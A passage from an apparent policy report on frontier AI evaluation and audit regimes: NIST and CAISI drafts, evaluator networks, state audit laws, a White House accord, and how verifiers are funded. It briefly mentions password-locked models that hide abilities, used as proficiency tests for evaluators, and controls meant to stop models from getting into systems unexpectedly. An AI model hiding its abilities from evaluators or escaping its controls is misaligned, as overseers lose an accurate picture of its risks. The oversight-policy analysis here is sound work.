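Official bodies have mostly avoided prescribing tests. NIST proposes to write a "zero draft" on how to test and evaluate AI, an early text for international standards bodies to develop. The draft won't go into specific methods because they are changing so fast. It is meant to help organisations design tests that suit their own systems. After handing it over, NIST will have no more influence on the final standard than a typical contributor.

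A framework that general may give little guidance on frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) therefore asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and pointed to the forum's own reports as a record of current practice. Developers know these tests well, but they could meet an appendix based on their own reports mostly by continuing what they already do.

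By February 2026, CAISI had invited public comment on its draft best practices for automated benchmarks, according to NIST (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of government institutes behind the joint tests described earlier, published guidance for third-party evaluators in July, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, but not China. Agreement among them is still limited. AISI's summary of their discussions lists basic open questions, such as which measurements evaluators should prioritise and how flexible a report template should be. Canada's institute has argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for hazardous data and details of jailbreaks. AISI also reports that France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first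 work out which decision a test is supposed to inform.

European standards work has less to do with frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), reviews existing ways to check whether an AI product meets its requirements. A report of this type describes practice and is not binding. The EU's Code of Practice remains more important for frontier models. Neither the Code nor the AI Act sets up an auditing profession, but Fortune reported that some readers think the two together imply a need for independent auditors.

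ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures. A developer could have excellent procedures and still train a dangerous model, so this certification can't replace testing.

### Audits that laws require and companies promise

Lawmakers have moved faster than the standards bodies. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires annual third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not name a body to approve them, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

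California's SB 813, enacted in September, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A developer could choose a California-designated organisation for the audit Illinois requires, which would add some check on the auditor.

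Annual audits aren't pre-deployment evaluations, though. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, according to a tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a developer could release around six models between one Illinois audit and the next. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months, or about one for every three releases.

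Connecticut has a pilot scheme that allows up to five approved organisations to assess AI systems. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient assessor.

The White House accord promises auditors sooner than any of these laws. On 3 December 2026, officials met the six signatories, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and set some dates, CNA reported:

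| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls, including ones to keep models from getting into systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

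Oddly, companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. The published milestones also don't specify the auditors' qualifications, what access they will have or whether they will publish anything, and each company appears free to choose its own auditors. Since the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a date breaks a public promise but not the law. The dates still let outsiders check progress, since by February anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are and whether the committees have met.

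### Whether it is too early for standards

The case for waiting to set standards is that tests go out of date quickly. A regulator that had made UK AISI's Zero Energy test the standard measure of hacking ability at the start of 2026 would already have needed a harder one. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluation could become a business of cheap checklists. Certificates from such a business might be worse than none, because customers and regulators would become less careful.

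Until standards are in place, developers evaluate themselves. Other industries often got strict rules only after people had died. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work. Industry can also support early rules, as aviation leaders did in 1926 when they backed federal certification because they thought aircraft wouldn't reach their full commercial potential without it.

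Setting standards for the conditions of testing first and for the methods later would resolve much of this dispute. Better science won't make secret contracts public or give evaluators enough time if they have only three days, so there is little to gain from delaying AEF-1. Early rules on methods could do damage, and Kalkar and colleagues would phase in those requirements as researchers validate each technique.

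Until then, they would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" when no reliable method exists or a company has withheld information. That would have been an accurate verdict on Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests. If regulators allowed release after this verdict, developers would lose very little by withholding information, but if they refused, immature methods could block nearly every frontier release, including harmless ones. Regulators could instead allow release only with the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but this works only for risks that safeguards can control.

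It may be easier to set standards for evaluators than for evaluations. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar tests for AI evaluators, with some unannounced and mixed in with routine cases where possible. A test could use one of the password-locked models described earlier, and evaluators would pass if they found the hidden ability. This would show which teams are poor at elicitation, though real abilities may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

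### What verifiers should examine

The two main proposals differ on what an audit should cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for conclusions about whole companies. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and they object that most of the new laws concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants needs to know how well it does that, and can't learn this from a report on whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

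They are right about the employer. For decisions about releasing a frontier model, the company-wide view is more useful, because attackers won't keep to the uses the developer intended. Some of the worst recent harm also came from agents that had no customers. A single verifier might struggle to do both jobs well, and Kalkar and colleagues would approve each organisation only for defined kinds of work.

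### Who pays

Developers now choose their outside evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities could go to another agency. A shortage of evaluators has so far limited such shopping around, but it could become easier as accounting and consulting firms enter the market. In September, for example, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid verifiers from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

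Their alternative is a compulsory fund. A designation body would decide which organisations qualify as verifiers. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from developers, assign a verifier to each job and pay it for completing agreed stages. A company could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose its own. The designation body would not do evaluations itself, which would avoid the overlap of roles that the Federation of American Scientists criticised in Executive Order 14409.

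One of their models is the PCAOB, the board that supervises auditors, which is funded by compulsory fees from public companies. But companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves, so even financial audit hasn't separated paying for an auditor from choosing one in the way they propose. American drug regulation, which they also cite, is a better precedent. Since 1992, drug companies' fees have helped to fund the government's reviews of their clinical trials, and a company can't choose a different regulator.

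Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a lighter version, a common fund that frontier companies would finance and the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The fund could begin without a new law, but companies could stop paying at any time, and the forum represents the developers whose models the assessors would test.

The cost looks manageable. If six developers each released six models a year and every model got an AAL-1 audit, the audits would cost about $11–22 million a year in total, based on estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For comparison, Meta alone initially gave $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year, to its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts.

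Time is a bigger problem. Verifiers would have to submit a detailed plan to bid for each job under the compulsory fund. Some evaluators have had as little as three working days with a new model, so choosing the verifier could take longer than the test. To avoid this delay, the administrator could assign teams to developers a year ahead and rotate the teams. The fund would also need other institutions that mostly don't exist yet, including bodies to certify individual evaluators and validate their methods.

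A fund would also leave some kinds of dependence in place. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group cited by Kalkar and colleagues, warns that many evaluators share social circles with developers' staff and think about AI risks in similar ways. Administrators could recruit evaluators from fields such as forensic science and aviation safety, but they would need training on frontier models, and most people who could train them belong to the same circles.
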